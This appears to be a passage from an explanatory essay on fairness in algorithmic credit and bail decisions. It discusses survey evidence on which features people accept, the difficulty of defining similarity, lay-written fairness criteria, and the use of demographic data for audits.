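Low consensus makes the process-fairness score hard to use. Many programs use far more than nine features, and COMPAS draws on 137 questions. If 99% of people accepted each question, and objections to different questions were independent, only about 25% would accept all of them (0.99¹³⁷). But if the same 1% objected every time, 99% would accept them all. The score therefore depends as much on whether people's objections overlap as on how many people object to each feature.

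Calculating this overlap requires each person's answers, not just the published averages. In the 2018 bail survey, 95% thought it fair to use current charges, 94% the defendant's record, 68% substance abuse, and 62% stability of work and housing. From these figures alone, the share who thought all four fair could be anywhere from 19% to 62%.

A developer could instead put each feature to a separate vote and drop those that most people reject. This works for school grades, which a large majority called unfair, but not for personality, where the workers split almost evenly and a different sample could reverse the result. The sample's makeup matters as well as its size, since conservatives accept most features more readily than liberals do. Someone has to decide whose ratings to use before an algorithm can use them to find the best combination of features.

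The questions about accuracy and disparity reduce the disagreement only a little. If using race makes predictions more accurate but also widens the racial gap, the accuracy answer counts in favour of using it and the disparity answer counts against it. The two scores don't determine which answer should prevail.

### Who decides which people are similar?

Individual fairness doesn't require a vote on which features to use, but it does require a measure of similarity, and the same disagreement arises over which features that measure should include. Suppose two loan applicants have the same income and debts, but one has moved five times and the other never has. If the measure ignores past addresses, the distance between them is 0 and they must get the same score. If each move adds 0.05 to the distance, their scores may differ by up to 0.25. Kiviat's respondents disagreed about whether past addresses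 should count, and the definition of individual fairness doesn't specify whether they should.

Individual fairness also does not guarantee that a program works well. A lender that gives every applicant a score of zero satisfies it for any choice of *d*. And if a lender uses a cut-off to turn scores into decisions, two applicants with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 can still get opposite decisions.

Corbett-Davies and Goel note that the best-known paper on individual fairness never specified how to measure similarity. They recommend treating people similarly if they pose a similar risk, based on the most accurate estimates available. By that standard, the man and the woman in the bail example differ, because his risk is 45% and hers is 30%. Someone who compares criminal records would call them alike. Both views are reasonable, but they disagree about whether sex may count, which is the question blindness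 is meant to settle.

Members of the public could instead supply part of the measure by rating features, since a developer could give no weight to any feature that most people call unfair. But these ratings don't show how much the remaining differences should matter, for instance whether two more arrests should count as much as a more serious charge. Asking about pairs of people comes closer to showing this. When Nguyen and colleagues asked about pairs of defendants, though, the answers split almost evenly, which is too little agreement to build a measure on.

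People's judgements about pairs also have to be consistent with each other. If Ann is very similar to Ben, and Ben is very similar to Carla, then Ann can't be very different from Carla under the usual definition of a distance. Survey answers may not satisfy this rule, especially if different people judge different pairs. If they don't, a developer could choose the distance that fits the answers best, but it would contradict some of them.

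Other answers raise a deeper problem. The Germans who told Szafran and Bach that people can't be compared were in effect rejecting any measure. To separate the shift worker from the drug dealer in Kiviat's survey, an insurer would have to find out why each person drives at night, which many customers would find more intrusive than the original tracker.

### Criteria that people wrote themselves

In most surveys, people judge criteria or features that researchers have chosen. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), 18 people without AI training wrote their own fairness criteria for a program that rates credit from 20 features. They first described fairness in their own words. Then, in sessions of about 95 minutes, they used software and the researchers' help to turn their ideas into tests that a computer could run.

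Eighteen people wrote 47 criteria, 29 about outcomes and 18 about how the program uses features. Twelve people wrote at least one criterion about the use of features, and eight wrote criteria of both types.

Nine people wanted to keep certain features out of the program's training, and they often excluded protected and unprotected features together. Under one person's test, a program failed if it was trained on gender, foreign-worker status or whether the applicant had given a telephone number. Another person wanted a lender to ignore gender, telephone and the purpose of the loan, and to judge people by their savings and salary, but could accept some use of age because "some age groups indeed have a higher risk". This person's view matches neither blindness, which would remove age, nor a demand for accuracy alone, which would allow any predictive feature.

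Others allowed gender into the program as long as it didn't affect the result. Some ranked the features, for instance by requiring credit history to matter more than everything else, which is a kind of rule that a list of banned inputs can't express.

The outcome criteria went beyond protected traits too. Of the 15 that applied a standard metric without changes, only two concerned age or gender. One participant, for example, wanted unskilled workers who would repay to have the same chance of a good rating as others who would repay. Three criteria limited how often the program rejected good borrowers, without comparing groups. Wrongly rejecting every group equally often would not be enough to satisfy someone who wrote only this kind of test.

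Before the participants wrote anything, the researchers explained which features the law protects. They later showed participants eight existing metrics, and the software had a section for rules about features. All this probably influenced what people wrote. But the software had no option for excluding a feature from training, so the researchers had to program those criteria by hand. This makes it less likely that participants got the idea from the software. The researchers recruited 18 participants, mainly through a university, so the study shows what kinds of criteria people can write but not how common each kind is in the population.

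The participants also didn't have to agree with one another. A bank probably couldn't satisfy all 47 criteria at once, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some metrics conflict. But participants allowed deviations of up to 20% from the ideal in most of their tests, and several required a program to pass only some of their criteria.

### Why audits need the data that blindness removes

One participant who wanted to exclude gender and foreign-worker status conceded that a bank might still collect them for "statistical reasons". A bank has good reason to do so, since it can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to which. Nobody would have discovered that a COMPAS score of seven means different things for men and women if the county hadn't recorded sex. Hinsch's alternative to blindness, which requires predictions to be equally reliable across groups, also needs this information. A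 rule against using sensitive attributes in decisions is compatible with collecting them, but a ban on holding them would make the rule's effects impossible to measure directly.

People may be willing to provide sensitive attributes for fairness checks. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Demographic Data Study* surveyed 4,046 British adults in December 2022 and January 2023 and weighted the answers to represent the adult population. When asked about giving demographic information to a third party that helps organisations check the fairness of their services, 65% said they would be comfortable and 10% said they would be uncomfortable. Only 36% were comfortable with an organisation predicting their characteristics from data it already held, and 23% were uncomfortable.

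Respondents also chose between pairs of scenarios whose details varied at random. They were about 13 percentage points more likely to choose a scenario if the data helped a hospital test a diagnostic tool than if it helped a car insurer test its prices. They were no more likely to choose a scenario in which a bank checked its lending than one with the insurer. They preferred giving their data to a national statistics agency or a university over a large technology company, by 12 or 13 points. They were less willing to share their sexuality or disability status than their ethnicity. If an organisation was going to guess their characteristics, they much preferred that it use their postcode rather than a photograph of their face.

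People who say they are comfortable sharing their race may still refuse when a real bank asks. If those who refuse differ from those who agree, the audit can mislead. In the first section's example, the lender approved 60% of group A and 42% of group B. Suppose everyone shares their race except half of the rejected applicants in group B, who expected to be rejected and didn't want to make matters worse. The records then show 420 approvals among 710 people in group B, or 59%, and the gap almost disappears.

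Guessing people's race from their postcode can misstate racial gaps in approval rates. If the lender labels all northerners as group A and all southerners as group B, it will calculate approval rates of 70% and 30%, which greatly exaggerates the gap. Weighting each postcode by the known share of each group living there gives the correct rates in this example, but only because the lender treats neighbours of different races alike. If it rejected Black applicants more often than their white neighbours, this method would not detect the difference.

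A trusted outside body could hold the data and report only group totals to the lender. The British respondents preferred arrangements where the data were de-identified or the organisation being tested never received them. Using an outside body would also make it harder for a loan officer to misuse the information, but it costs money, and small lenders may have too few applicants for reliable totals.

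### Combining limits on inputs with checks on groups

No single criterion covers everything that survey respondents object to. The table applies three of them to problems from earlier examples.

| Problem | Blindness | Process fairness | Comparison of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lender uses the last digit of phone numbers | Allows it | Rules it out if people object | Allows it if the groups do equally well |
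| Postcode creates a racial gap in approvals | Allows it | Rules it out only if people object to postcode | Reveals it |
| A sex-blind bail program overestimates women's risk | Requires the program to ignore sex | May do the same, as most people reject the use of gender | Reveals it |

The survey evidence fits best with combining limits on inputs with comparisons of groups. A lender could first remove features that large majorities reject regardless of their politics, such as grocery purchases and browsing history. The surveys provide no clear guidance on features that divide people, such as past addresses, so a court or regulator would have to decide and explain its reasons.

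Race, sex and age could stay out of the program by default, except where leaving them out demonstrably harms the people concerned. The evidence for such exceptions is stronger for sex than for race. In the 2016 survey, most workers accepted using gender if it improved accuracy, but not using race. Nyarko and colleagues found that opinion on race can shift when people read that using it would correct an error, so the reason for an exception seems to matter a lot.

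The lender would then compare the groups' approval rates and errors, using data that the program never sees. It has to do this after removing unpopular features, because removing them can widen a gap between groups. A lender that drops income and credit history to protect privacy but keeps postcode ends up close to the bank that judges people only by where they live.

It is better to investigate a gap between groups than to eliminate it regardless of the consequences. In the diabetes data, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients have a risk above the screening threshold. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues show that screening 85% of each group would mean testing white patients with a risk of only 1% and turning away Asian patients with a risk of over 2%, which would leave both groups worse off. In lending, a developer who finds a gap can look for a model that is about as accurate but has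 a smaller gap, and model multiplicity suggests that such a model will often exist.

Limits on inputs have a downside even if the groups do equally well. Liang and colleagues prove that if an algorithm may use group membership, banning any other input that would affect its decisions makes every regulator in their model worse off, even if the input is biased against one group. But those regulators care only about errors and how errors differ between groups. Someone who thinks a lender should not know what people eat may reasonably accept more errors to keep that information from the lender.

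Developers can build this trade-off into the software. Belitz, Jiang and Bosch (2021), in *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, propose a feature-selection method with an "unfairness weight", which sets how much unfairness counts against accuracy. Choosing the weight is a moral decision. With the five-point loss of accuracy in the 2016 bail analysis, a court that assessed 10,000 defendants would make about 500 more wrong predictions, detaining some people needlessly and releasing others who go on to reoffend. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked workers to suppose that a feature improved accuracy, but didn't tell them by how much, so the workers' answers can't show whether people would accept that many extra errors to keep age, sex and race out.
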